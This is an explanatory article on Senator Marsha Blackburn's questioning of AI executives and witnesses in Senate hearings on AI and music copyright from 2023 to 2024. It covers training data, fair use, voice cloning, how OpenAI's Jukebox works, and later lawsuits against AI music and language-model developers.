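# Marsha Blackburn's questioning in Senate hearings on AI and copyright, 2023–2024

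## Blackburn, Nashville's music business and the law in early 2023

Marsha Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee and the state's governor-elect. In 2023 and 2024 she took part in three Senate hearings on generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound after learning patterns from very large collections of existing works. Throughout, she demanded on behalf of musicians that AI companies get consent before using a song, voice or likeness, and that they pay for it.

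The demand covers two activities that the law treats very differently. The first is training a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using many examples and requires copying those examples. The second is using a finished model to produce a digital replica, a highly realistic copy of a real person's voice or appearance. Copyright governs the copying done in training but mostly does not cover the imitation of a voice, which in early 2023 came under laws that varied from state to state.

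All three hearings took place in subcommittees of the Senate Judiciary Committee, though not in the same one.

| Date | Subcommittee | Chair | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence |
| July 12, 2023 | Intellectual Property | Chris Coons (D-Del.) | Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property – Part II: Copyright |
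| April 30, 2024 | Intellectual Property | Chris Coons (D-Del.) | The NO FAKES Act: Protecting Americans from Unauthorized Digital Replicas |

Blackburn's best-known exchange on music came in the May 2023 hearing, which covered AI regulation in general and included testimony from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Coons and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, the senior Republican on the intellectual property subcommittee, led the other two sessions. Democrats controlled the Senate throughout, so Blackburn asked her questions as a member of the minority.

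### Two decades of music bills

Blackburn came to the subject through her job running the Tennessee Film, Entertainment, and Music Commission from 1995 to 1997. She entered the US House in 2003, moved to the Senate in 2019, and by August 2022 sat on the intellectual property subcommittee. She will leave the Senate to become governor on January 16, 2027, after a narrow win. Bacallao (2026) put her share of the vote at 45.5% in *Blackburn pivots to affordability after surviving blue wave as Tennessee governor-elect*.

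In her first year in the House, Blackburn founded the Congressional Songwriters Caucus with Lloyd Doggett, a Texas Democrat. BMI (2003), which collects royalties for songwriters, reported that she had also joined 40 songwriters and other music workers in Washington to back the record labels' campaign against illegal downloading. The campaign followed the rise of Napster, a free service that let millions of people copy recordings from one another's computers from 1999 to 2001 without paying the musicians. Courts shut it down, but US revenue from recorded music fell by about half over the next decade and a half. Economists dispute how much of the fall file-sharing caused, but many musicians concluded that a technology can wreck their income before the law adapts.

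Blackburn's longest campaign concerns radio royalties. American AM and FM stations pay songwriters when they play a record but pay performers nothing, an arrangement that almost no other developed country shares, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US takes first step towards paying artists for radio play* (2015). Satellite and internet radio do pay performers. Blackburn supported a bill to close the gap in 2009. In 2014 she tried instead to pressure broadcasters with a bill described in Eggerton's *Eshoo, Blackburn Team on Retrans/Performance Tax Bill*. It would have barred a company from charging cable systems to carry its television stations if it also owned radio stations that paid performers no royalty. The broadcasters' association objected that this would "devalue local broadcasting," and the bill did not get past a subcommittee.

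The Fair Play Fair Pay Act, which Blackburn introduced in 2015 with the New York Democrat Jerrold Nadler, would have amended copyright law itself. It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB1733*, and a 2017 version also failed. In the Senate, she and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, sponsored a successor, the American Music Fairness Act, which is still pending. It had roughly a dozen co-sponsors in July 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026), while a bill to require AM radios in new cars had 370.

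Blackburn had a long record on this subject before anyone in Congress was asking about AI, though her efforts on radio had failed. She backed one major law that passed, the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which overhauled the licensing of songs to streaming services. She did not always side with rights owners. In October 2011 she co-sponsored the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill against foreign piracy sites, but on January 19, 2012, a day after Wikipedia and other sites went dark in protest, she called for Congress to "scrap the bill and start over," according to the timeline in ProPublica's *SOPA Opera* (2012).

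### The case from Nashville

When Blackburn appeals to Nashville, she is in effect arguing that many Tennesseans make their living from music, that AI lets other people use their words and voices without paying, and that the Constitution entitles them to the benefit of their work.

The premise about livelihoods holds up, but estimates of the number of jobs vary widely by source. The Tennessee Entertainment Commission's *Impact of the Creative Economy in Tennessee* (2025) counted 23,737 jobs in the state's music industries in 2024, with $3.1 billion in earnings and $7 billion in gross state product. The industry's own job figure, available when Blackburn spoke in 2023, was far higher. Skates (2021), in *'50 States Of Music' Website Shows Economic Impact Of Music Industry*, gave 61,617 jobs and $5.8 billion. Much of the gap probably arises because the state counted only people who work in six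 music industries, while industry studies of this kind also include jobs that music spending supports in other trades. The Nashville Area Chamber of Commerce (2020) similarly gave figures for Nashville of 80,757 jobs with linked businesses and 16,298 without them. The narrower counts are a better guide to who would lose out if machines replaced human singers.

Half of the 23,737 jobs counted in the state, 11,873 of them, fall under "independent artists, writers, and performers," a federal category that includes novelists and painters as well as musicians. These workers earned an average of $53,455 a year, against $137,326 in record production and distribution. A 2024 survey of 4,200 music professionals around Nashville found a similar average of $52,000 a year from music, with more than half working in music full time, according to WMOT's *Nashville Indie Music Advocates Hit 2025 With New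 Data And Ideas* (2024). Since 85% of respondents had over ten years in the business, newcomers presumably earn less. Blackburn's concern is easy to understand, because these workers have modest incomes and no employer to bargain for them.

Tennessee's music employment grew by about a third between 2019 and 2024, with no visible drop in the total from AI during ChatGPT's first two years. This is weak evidence that AI did no harm, because a job count doesn't measure the fees a session singer loses, and the state was still publishing 2024 figures in July 2026.

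In a May 2023 interview with Fox News, Blackburn described a meeting with the Nashville Technology Council and conversations with "so many of the musicians." She said they worried that someone would get a song's lyrics from ChatGPT and add a cloned voice (Garth Brooks was one of her examples), and "the artist makes no money." Two months later she told the Washington Examiner, in *Marsha Blackburn seeks to tighten regulations to protect Tennessee musicians from AI*, that she had heard similar worries from artists, songwriters and the Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade group. In the two interviews, she did not name any musician who had lost income. Songs with a synthetic Drake had already spread on social media, but the harm she described was still mostly a prediction.

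### A power, not a guarantee

Blackburn told Fox News that AI platforms were depriving artists of "their constitutional right to benefit from their work." She had used similar constitutional language for years. Around 2011 she promised songwriters on Music Row "some protection under Article I, Section 8 of the Constitution," as Belmont University's *Congresswoman Marsha Blackburn Kicks Off Copyright Forum* recounts, and in her 2012 statement on the piracy bill she referred to "constitutionally guaranteed property rights."

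The wording of the Constitution is narrower. Article I, Section 8 lists what Congress "shall have Power" to do. Clause 8 gives it the power "To promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts" by "securing for limited ..." to their writings and discoveries. The clause allows Congress to create copyrights but does not require it to, and a songwriter cannot sue anyone under the clause alone. In *Wheaton v. Peters* (1834), the Supreme Court held that an author's exclusive right in a published work came from the statute Congress had passed, and that the author had to meet the statute's conditions to have that right.

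The part of her case about voices faces a further difficulty, because the clause covers "Writings" and a voice is not one. In 1879 the Supreme Court struck down a trademark law that Congress had passed under the same clause, and Congress later based trademark protection on its power over interstate commerce instead. A federal right in a person's voice would probably have to rest on that power too.

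Her claim is stronger as politics than as law. The framers named authors' rights in the Constitution and left Congress to secure them, which supports her statement to Fox News after the Altman hearing that Congress would need to step in. But the text doesn't specify what Congress should grant, and it is compatible with both a right to be paid and a right to refuse.

### What copyright covers in a song

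Every recorded song has two copyrights. One covers the musical work, meaning the melody and lyrics, and first belongs to the songwriter, who often assigns it to a publisher. The other covers the sound recording, meaning a particular performance of the song, and usually belongs to a record label. When an American FM station plays Whitney Houston's recording of "I Will Always Love You," it pays royalties for the musical work, which Dolly Parton wrote, but owes nothing to Houston's estate or her label.

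Neither the song copyright nor the recording copyright covers a style or a voice. Copyright protects specific expression, not ideas or methods, so anyone may write a song in Parton's style. The federal statute limits the recording copyright to the actual sounds on the recording and expressly allows independent imitation, however close. A label can therefore stop someone from copying its master tape, but it has no copyright claim against a new recording by a perfect mimic. It is less clear whether the output of a cloning model trained on the master tape counts as independent imitation, because the developer did copy the tape earlier.

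A singer who objects to mimicry has to rely on the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, image, likeness or voice. The standard example is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency asked Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial, and when she declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to copy her performance. The agency had permission to use the song, so no one had infringed a copyright. A federal appeals court still allowed Midler to sue under California law because the agency had deliberately imitated a distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

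Midler's remedy depended on California law. The right of publicity is mainly a matter of state law, which varies. Some states protect a voice, some protect only a name or picture, and some have no statute. Tennessee's 1984 statute covered name, photograph and likeness, and the state did not add voice until it passed the ELVIS Act in 2024. In early 2023, the statute therefore did not clearly address the harm Blackburn was complaining about.

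### Fair use and the question of training

Training raises a different problem, since a developer who copies songs into a dataset is doing something copyright normally forbids without permission. The usual defense is fair use, the rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges decide it case by case on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it adds something new;
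- the nature of the original work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones;
- how much of the work the user copied, and how important that part was;
- the effect on the market for the original or on its value.

Both sides have plausible arguments. A developer would argue that extracting statistical patterns is a new purpose, and that the model does not normally output copies of the songs it was trained on. A songwriter would answer that the company copied entire creative works, for profit, to build a machine whose output competes with them. This last objection concerns market substitution, the harm to a copyright owner when a new product replaces the original work in its market. The concept is hard to apply here because the rival song may not resemble any single original.

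When Blackburn questioned Altman in May 2023, no court had ruled on generative AI training, and it was unclear whether the law required an AI company to get a musician's permission before training on their work. Blackburn had already shown an interest in fair use by filing a brief in a Supreme Court case over Andy Warhol's use of a photograph. According to *Blackburn Champions Intellectual Property Rights In Brief To Supreme Court* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2022), she wanted the justices to "protect intellectual property rights."

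### Being paid and being asked

If AI companies did have to deal with musicians, they could do so on two quite different models, and Blackburn has supported both.

Under a statutory license, internet and satellite radio services that meet certain conditions may play any commercially released recording without asking permission. They pay a rate negotiated by the parties or set by the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three federal judges. The royalties go to SoundExchange, the US body that collects and distributes them. By law, half goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artist and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. *Performance Rights Act Back in Congress* (Skates, 2009) reported that the 2009 radio bill, which Blackburn supported, would have extended much the same system to AM and FM. Artists would have been paid when a station played their recordings, but they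 could not have refused permission, even if they objected to the station's politics.

An on-demand service such as Spotify has to negotiate for recordings, and the owner can refuse. Taylor Swift and her Nashville label pulled her albums from Spotify in November 2014. Pandora, then an internet radio service, could keep playing them without permission. Blackburn's 2019 radio bill moved toward the on-demand model by promising copyright owners "new consent rights," according to *Senator Blackburn, Rep. Nadler Lead Bipartisan Effort to Modernize Music Copyright Law* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2019).

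Requiring consent protects artists better than a royalty does if they own their recordings. But labels own most well-known recordings, so the label decides whether to consent, and the artist gets whatever share the contract allows. SoundExchange pays featured artists directly, even those who still owe their label an advance. A Nashville singer who doesn't control the masters could plausibly do better with royalties from a license the label can't refuse than with a consent requirement the label controls.

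## Questions to OpenAI's Sam Altman in May 2023

Altman testified on May 16, 2023, alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Blackburn began with privacy, then told Altman that Tennessee's artists "should be able to decide" whether AI companies train on their songs and images. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records two reasons she gave for thinking OpenAI had already done so. OpenAI's music model Jukebox offered "re-renditions in the style of Garth Brooks," which suggested to her that it had learned from his songs. The weekend before the hearing, she had also typed "Write me a song that sounds like Garth Brooks" and received "a different version of 'Simple Man.'"

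Blackburn asked Altman who owned AI-generated material, and whether she could remake a song with content from her favorite artist and own the result. Altman replied that "creators deserve control over how their creations are used" but did not address ownership. When she cut in to ask how he would compensate artists, he said OpenAI was talking to musicians and visual artists, who held many different opinions. She asked whether he favored "something like SoundExchange," which collects digital radio royalties. He said he wasn't familiar with it, and she told him to get back to her.

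Blackburn then asked whether OpenAI would commit not to train ChatGPT, Jukebox or any other model on copyrighted works, or use artists' voices and likenesses, "without first receiving their consent." Altman answered that Jukebox was a research release that got little use. "We've lived through Napster," Blackburn said, referring to the file-sharing service. She soon moved on to the Copyright Office without getting a yes or no answer.

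Blackburn had cited OpenAI's recent promise not to train on consumer data as a precedent, but it was weaker than she implied. The promise she seems to have had in mind covered customers who built OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI could still train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user turned that off.

Altman made his strongest statement in support of creators near the end. "No matter what the law is," he said, creators should get "significant upside benefit," and people "totally deserve control" over the use of their likenesses. He did not specify a price, mechanism or date. *Capitol Hill Held Discussion About AI*, the Recording Academy's account of the hearing, also concluded that he had no plan for paying artists.

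### Which program wrote the song

Blackburn almost certainly used ChatGPT for her test. She had mentioned her ChatGPT account minutes earlier, and "write me a song" is the kind of request people type into a chatbot. In May 2023, ChatGPT could write lyrics but could not produce audio. Jukebox produces audio from a genre, an artist and a set of lyrics. According to OpenAI's page *Jukebox*, rendering one minute of audio took about nine hours, so she is unlikely to have used it for a casual weekend experiment.

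Her question also mentioned MIDI files, which store instructions for playing notes rather than recorded sound. This detail points to a third program, described in OpenAI's *MuseNet* (2019), which learned from hundreds of thousands of such files.

The ChatGPT test is weak evidence about what the model was trained on. The best-known songs called "Simple Man" are by Lynyrd Skynyrd and Charlie Daniels, not Brooks. Blackburn didn't read the lyrics aloud, so the transcript doesn't show whether ChatGPT copied lines or only reused a title, which copyright doesn't protect. A chatbot could also produce a passable imitation of Brooks after being trained on reviews and fan pages. Long passages of identical wording would be much better evidence than a similar style.

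Such evidence exists for other songs. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and could reproduce them in response to simple prompts. Blackburn was probably right that ChatGPT had learned from copyrighted lyrics, though her test didn't establish it.

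### How Jukebox imitated a singer

Her inference is much stronger for Jukebox. *Jukebox* (Dhariwal, Jun and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset of 1.2 million scraped songs, half of them in English, paired with lyrics and details such as artist, album and genre.

The system first compressed the audio. A four-minute song at CD quality contains about 10 million measurements of the sound wave, too many for a model to handle directly, so an encoder replaced them with a much shorter string of codes, each drawn from a list of 2,048. At the coarsest level, one code stood for 128 measurements. A model with five billion adjustable numbers then learned to predict each code from the ones before it. Finally, two smaller models filled in detail, and a decoder turned the codes back into sound.

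During the prediction step, the researchers also gave the model each song's artist and genre. The model learned which patterns of sound went with which name, so a user could later steer the output toward an artist by choosing a name. This works only because the model was trained on recordings labeled with that name. The paper uses "re-renditions," the word Blackburn used, for samples made from combinations of artist and lyrics "that exist in our training data." If OpenAI did present a Brooks sample as a re-rendition, his songs were in the training data almost by definition.

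The paper also describes what the model took from those recordings. The researchers tried to generate hip hop and punk in the style of the country singer Alan Jackson, but the results stayed close to country because the artist's name outweighed the genre. Samples based on Céline Dion kept her distinctive vibrato. Dhariwal and colleagues found none of the re-renditions "noticeably similar to the original songs," although a bass line or a melodic interval occasionally echoed the source. They judged this by ear, so the finding is fairly weak. When they gave the model 12 seconds of a real song that included singing, the continuation was more likely to follow the original tune before drifting into new material after about 30 seconds.

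Jukebox raised two problems for singers. OpenAI had copied recordings to train it, and it could imitate a singer's voice without reproducing a song, an imitation that copyright law mostly allows. Altman was right that Jukebox was only a research release, and ten musicians who tried it early did not find it immediately useful. But OpenAI had published the finished model for anyone to download, and its research purpose matters mainly to whether copying the recordings was fair use.

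### The reply on SoundExchange

The hearing record contains no answer to Blackburn's SoundExchange question. Senators can send witnesses written questions after a hearing, but the record lists none from her. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) answered four other senators on June 22 and did not mention SoundExchange. The record does not show whether OpenAI replied to her office directly.

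Tillis asked whether creators would get control over the use of their works in training. Altman wrote in response that OpenAI did not believe "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted," but that it understood creators' concerns and could offer a way to opt out. He noted that website owners could already block Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI used, and pointed to paid licenses, such as one with the image library Shutterstock.

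An opt-out is much weaker than the consent Blackburn had asked for, because it allows copying unless the artist objects. Blocking Common Crawl doesn't help a songwriter whose lyrics appear on someone else's website, because only the site's owner can block it. Tillis had also asked about works already used to train OpenAI's models, and Altman offered no remedy for those. In May 2024 OpenAI promised a tool called Media Manager that would let creators register their works and choose whether to exclude them from training. OpenAI said the tool would be ready by 2025 but missed that date.

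SoundExchange's chief executive, Michael Huppe, applauded Blackburn in VentureBeat's *Artists deserve fairness and control over AI use, says SoundExchange CEO* and said that creators should choose how AI uses their work. He imagined "an organized licensing structure" that would define what companies could scrape, with AI companies sharing part of their profits. SoundExchange had already helped found the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition promoting principles for AI in the arts. In 2024 it announced a registry where owners of recordings could state whether AI companies could train on them.

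### Back to Jukebox in July

Blackburn returned to the subject on July 25, 2023, when the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, she said that AI trained on an artist's sound and songs would be "robbing them of the ability to be compensated." She again cited Jukebox, which she said OpenAI "is experimenting with." Altman had told the committee a month earlier that OpenAI had done no significant work on Jukebox since its release.

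She also said that the country singer Martina McBride had to refresh a Spotify country playlist 13 times before it suggested a song by a woman. This is a real complaint about AI and musicians' incomes, but it concerns software that recommends existing recordings, so a rule requiring consent for training would not address it.

Blackburn asked Russell how the creative community could still make a living. He said he was no expert on copyright and suggested calling Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at Berkeley. He thought current law on plagiarism would apply if a system happened to produce an existing melody, but said the law "simply wasn't ready" for this technology. Amodei and Bengio didn't respond on music. Less than three months later, Universal and other music publishers sued Amodei's company, Anthropic, in federal court in Nashville over its use of song lyrics. The case later moved to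 California, where a judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery," according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

### Who owns an AI-made song

Altman could have answered part of the ownership question by citing OpenAI's terms of use, which at the time gave users whatever rights the company held in ChatGPT's output. But OpenAI could transfer a copyright only if one existed. Two months before the hearing, the Copyright Office had said it would register only the parts of a work that a human had created.

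The courts have since backed the office. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture, listing his AI system as its only author. A federal judge ruled against him in August 2023, an appeals court agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had named the machine as sole author, the case didn't settle how much human work copyright requires. The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report, concluding that prompts alone generally don't give a user enough control to count as an author, though people can own lyrics they wrote or a creative arrangement of AI output.

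Under these rules, someone who typed Blackburn's request would own no copyright in the lyrics that came back. Copyright law also denies protection to any part of a new work that unlawfully uses existing material, such as content from a favorite artist, and the owner of that material could sue. Since anyone may copy machine-made songs, people have one less incentive to flood the market with them. The benefit to musicians is limited, because songs that nobody owns can still compete with theirs for listeners.

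### Record companies and music generators

OpenAI did not turn Jukebox into a product, but Suno and Udio built what Blackburn had feared: tools that generate finished songs, vocals included, from a typed description. The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. The settlements included licenses for new services, and the labels said artists could choose whether to take part.

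Universal and Sony have not settled with Suno. In September 2026 they sued it again over its v6 models, which Suno had presented as a partnership with the music industry (Schwarzkopp, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, 2026). The labels argue that Suno found an indirect way to train on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Suno replied that it had trained v6 on licensed content, its users' creations and its own work (Begeek, *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent*, 2026). The labels presumably object to the use of the users' creations. If older Suno models learned from unlicensed recordings and then generated those songs, v6 learned indirectly from the same recordings.

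The suit covers 60,202 recordings, and damages could reach $9 billion. Suno admitted in October that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and used a program to download audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), so nobody has to infer this from style. Suno argues that this was fair use. On October 30 it asked the court to pause the new suit until a ruling on fair use in the first one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

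Sony has filed a second suit in New York against an AI music company, presumably Udio, after a court refused to let it expand the first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. GEMA has obtained a ruling in Munich that Suno disputes.

### Where consent and royalties conflict

Blackburn asked Altman both to seek artists' consent and to support a payment system like SoundExchange. But digital radio services that pay through SoundExchange don't need artists' permission, and a similar license for AI would let a company train on Garth Brooks's recordings over his objection. Brooks is an awkward example for such a license because he kept his albums off iTunes and Spotify for years.

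SoundExchange is also a poor fit for the test she described, because it pays digital radio royalties to performers and record labels, and ChatGPT had given her lyrics. Paying songwriters for the lyrics to "Simple Man" would require a separate system.

Dividing the money would be hard too. A digital radio service can log every play, but a model doesn't play the recordings it learned from, and nobody can yet reliably measure how much each one contributed to a new song. An equal split is simple but pays very little. If a developer put $12 million into a fund for Jukebox's 1.2 million songs, each song would earn $10, shared among everyone with a claim on it.

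Huppe's proposal avoids the conflict by making participation voluntary and sharing the fees among owners who agree. But a developer could train only on those owners' recordings, so owners who declined would keep control of theirs but earn nothing.

The settlements with Suno and Udio follow the consent model and have already led to a dispute over who gets paid. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the AI settlement money (Tech Times, *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, 2026). Unlike with digital radio, no statute guarantees session players a share when a label negotiates its own AI deal.

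## The July 2023 copyright hearing

Five witnesses appeared before the intellectual property subcommittee on July 12, 2023. Jeffrey Harleston was general counsel of Universal Music Group, and Ben Brooks ran public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Karla Ortiz, an illustrator on Marvel films, was already suing Stability. The others were Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, and Matthew Sag, an Emory University law professor who specializes in fair use. Blackburn used nearly all of her five minutes to question Harleston and Sag, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024).

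### Harleston and the fake Drake song

In April 2023 an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve," a song with synthetic vocals imitating Drake and The Weeknd, two Universal artists. Streaming services removed it within about two weeks. YouTube said it had acted on a copyright notice about a sample in the track, reportedly Metro Boomin's short producer tag. Without the sample, Universal would have had a much weaker copyright claim, because copyright doesn't cover a voice.

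Blackburn said the song had made many people realize that publicity rights existed only in state law. She gave Harleston "about 30 seconds" to explain why state laws were not enough. He said they were inconsistent and had begun to explain that a federal right should count as intellectual property when she interrupted, saying, "I am going to help you out with this." She said a "federally preemptive" law, one that displaces state laws on the same subject, would provide more of a "constitutional guarantee" to Ortiz's works, and Harleston agreed.

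In his opening statement, he had asked for a federal right that would "clarify and harmonize" state protections, without mentioning preemption. Later in the hearing, he told Senator Amy Klobuchar that "the preemptive element of it is critical." He may have held that view all along, but his exchange with Blackburn is poor evidence because she supplied the answer. She also confused publicity rights with copyright. A publicity law would not protect Ortiz's paintings, which copyright already covers.

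The point she interrupted was probably more important. The federal law Section 230 protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what users upload, but not from intellectual property claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a claim under a state publicity law counts as an intellectual property claim. If Congress created a federal right and labeled it intellectual property, platforms would lose that protection nationwide for claims under the new right. Harleston told Klobuchar that platforms needed "a hook beyond copyright" to take down deepfakes.

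Blackburn then asked whether streaming platforms should be "the arbiter" of AI content. Harleston said the platforms were in a challenging position, but that in some cases it was clear what someone had submitted. She interrupted to suggest that "a knowing and willingness standard would be nice." He agreed that it would be "very nice."

Blackburn's standard would be fairly generous to platforms. A service would be liable only if it knew it was carrying an unauthorized imitation, whereas ordinary copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge. The service wouldn't have to check every upload, but somebody would still have to tell it that a voice was fake, and it would have to decide whether to believe them, so her question about the arbiter remained open. "Heart on My Sleeve" was an easy case because press coverage had already identified the vocals as synthetic.

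She invited Harleston to send a longer written answer about state laws, and he promised to follow up. The published record's table of contents lists his replies to Tillis but none to her.

### Brooks on payment and opt-outs

Blackburn asked Brooks no questions, although Stability was the only AI developer at the hearing that defended training on unlicensed work. Responding to other senators, he explained that Stability had started with a public list of five billion image links and captions, filtered it, and trained Stable Diffusion on about two billion of the images. When Coons asked whether Stability paid the images' owners, Brooks talked about the importance of scale and diversity. Senator Mazie Hirono pressed him, and he conceded that for the initial training "there is no arrangement in place."

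Brooks's defense was fair use. In his written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, he argued that models learn "unprotectable ideas, facts, and structures" and do not store the training images. The second claim was too strong, because memorization did happen, though rarely. In January 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had tested 350,000 of the most heavily duplicated training images and recovered about a hundred near-copies from Stable Diffusion.

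Brooks offered artists an opt-out. Stability had received requests covering more than 160 million images and promised to honor them in upcoming models. Even if all of those images had been in the two-billion-image set, about 92% of it would have remained. He also said the people who compiled the data had respected robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs what they may collect from a website. But many owners used that file to let search engines find their pages, and allowing that is not the same as agreeing to train an image generator. Only a site's owner could use robots.txt, as with the Common Crawl block Altman had mentioned.

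Senator Alex Padilla asked how a finished model could unlearn a picture. Brooks said that Stability took opt-outs into account when it retrained from scratch, but that some releases were adjusted versions of an earlier model and might keep its "basic knowledge." Ortiz wanted developers to start with public domain works and license everything else. She said many artists don't know that their work is in a dataset or how to write a robots.txt file. Harleston made a similar objection and added that some artists don't want to license their work at any price, citing the Beatles, who had stayed off streaming services for years.

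Stability soon treated music differently. It trained its Stable Audio generator, launched in September 2023, on a licensed music library. Two months later Ed Newton-Rex, who had led the audio team, resigned because he disagreed with the company's position that unlicensed training was fair use. A question from Blackburn about songs at the July hearing might have revealed this difference.

### Sag and commercial replacement

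Blackburn told Sag that in the music industry fair use had become "a fairly useful way to steal my property." She then asked whether unlicensed training could be fair use when the output "replaces or competes with the human-generated work."

"Commercial replacement should not be the test," Sag answered. He said the test was whether the use was "significantly transformative," which for AI depended on whether the output too closely resembled the works used in training. He cited software cases in which companies had copied a rival's program to learn how to make compatible products, then sold competing products that contained none of the rival's protected code. Courts called the copying fair. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for instance, a developer had taken apart Sega's game code to sell its own games for Sega's console.

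Earlier, Sag had described training as "non-expressive use," his term for copying that doesn't deliver the original expression to a human audience. Search engines and plagiarism detectors copy this way. He thought training was usually fair use, but not if a model reproduced its training material, and he warned that developers who ignored good practice could lose the defense. Blackburn's time ran out before she could challenge any of this, and she closed by repeating the line about fair use.

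The software analogy is weaker for songs than for code. Courts allowed the copying of programs partly because competitors needed the functional parts to make compatible products, and copyright protects functional parts weakly. Songs don't need to be compatible with each other, so an AI developer has to argue instead that the patterns it extracts from them are as free to use as a technical specification.

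### What *Warhol* decided

Both Blackburn and Sag relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation for the Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2023), which the justices had decided less than two months earlier. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith licensed her portrait of the musician Prince to *Vanity Fair* for $400, as a reference for one illustration. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made 16 works from the photo. In 2016, after Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one of them to the magazine's publisher for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing.

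The court ruled 7–2 for Goldsmith, but only on the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use. The foundation had argued that Warhol's version was transformative because it conveyed a new meaning. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a new meaning was not enough. If a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, the factor probably counts against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. Both pictures were portraits of Prince that illustrated magazine stories about him.

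Sag's summary was therefore incomplete. Sotomayor called substitution "copyright's *bête noire*" and tied the first factor to it. She distinguished that factor, which concerns whether two works have substitutable purposes, from the fourth, which concerns actual or potential market substitution. Sag was right that economic harm doesn't settle the first factor, but Blackburn had asked about fair use as a whole, and Congress also requires judges to consider the market.

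Blackburn read too much into the ruling. Warhol's picture visibly reproduced the photograph, while an AI country song may contain nothing recognizable from any particular record. The court also considered only the 2016 license and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the pictures. By the same logic, a judge could find the copying done in training lawful and a particular output infringing, or the reverse.

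### Her phrase about "fair use protections for creators"

Blackburn told Sag that she had filed a brief in *Warhol* "arguing for strong, fair use protections for creators." Fair use is a defense for the person who copies, but the brief shows that she meant protection from an expansive version of it. She wrote that the foundation's test would remove copyright "whenever a copycat artist subjectively intended to impart a new meaning," according to Communications Daily's *Tennessee Republicans Defend Songwriters in SCOTUS IP Case* (2022).

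According to the Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs Reveal Warhol Foundation’s Flawed Transformative Use Theory*, she also argued that the foundation's test would ignore whether a use was commercial and negate the fourth factor. She wanted judges to weigh all four factors. This argument supports her question to Sag better than the Supreme Court's opinion does, because the justices did not have a dispute over the fourth factor before them.

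But creators also need fair use. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the leading case on parody, a Nashville publisher sued the rap group 2 Live Crew over its version of "Oh, Pretty Woman," and the Supreme Court sided with the group on the main legal question. Blackburn told Fox News that the *Warhol* decision was "a tremendous win" for artists. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that it would "stifle creativity of every sort," partly because copyright owners sometimes refuse licenses for work they dislike.

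### Market harm in the AI cases

The Copyright Office came close to Blackburn's position in a report it released in pre-publication form in May 2025. It concluded that only some training would be fair use. It said that commercial training on vast numbers of works to generate material that competes with them in existing markets goes beyond established fair use, especially if the developer obtained the works illegally. The office rejected the idea that training is inherently non-expressive, because a language model learns how writers choose and arrange words. It also accepted a theory called market dilution, under which large numbers of AI works can harm an author's market even if none of them copies the author's book. The office acknowledged that this theory was new, and its view doesn't bind judges.

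Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about dilution the following month. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training the Claude models on books was fair use. The authors hadn't alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup compared their fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library. Anthropic settled those claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

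Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria also found for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but he rejected Alsup's schoolchildren comparison. He reasoned that a model lets one person generate countless competing works, so training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The 13 authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's model was diluting the market for their books. His opinion is the best judicial support so far for Blackburn's question, though he required plaintiffs to prove replacement.

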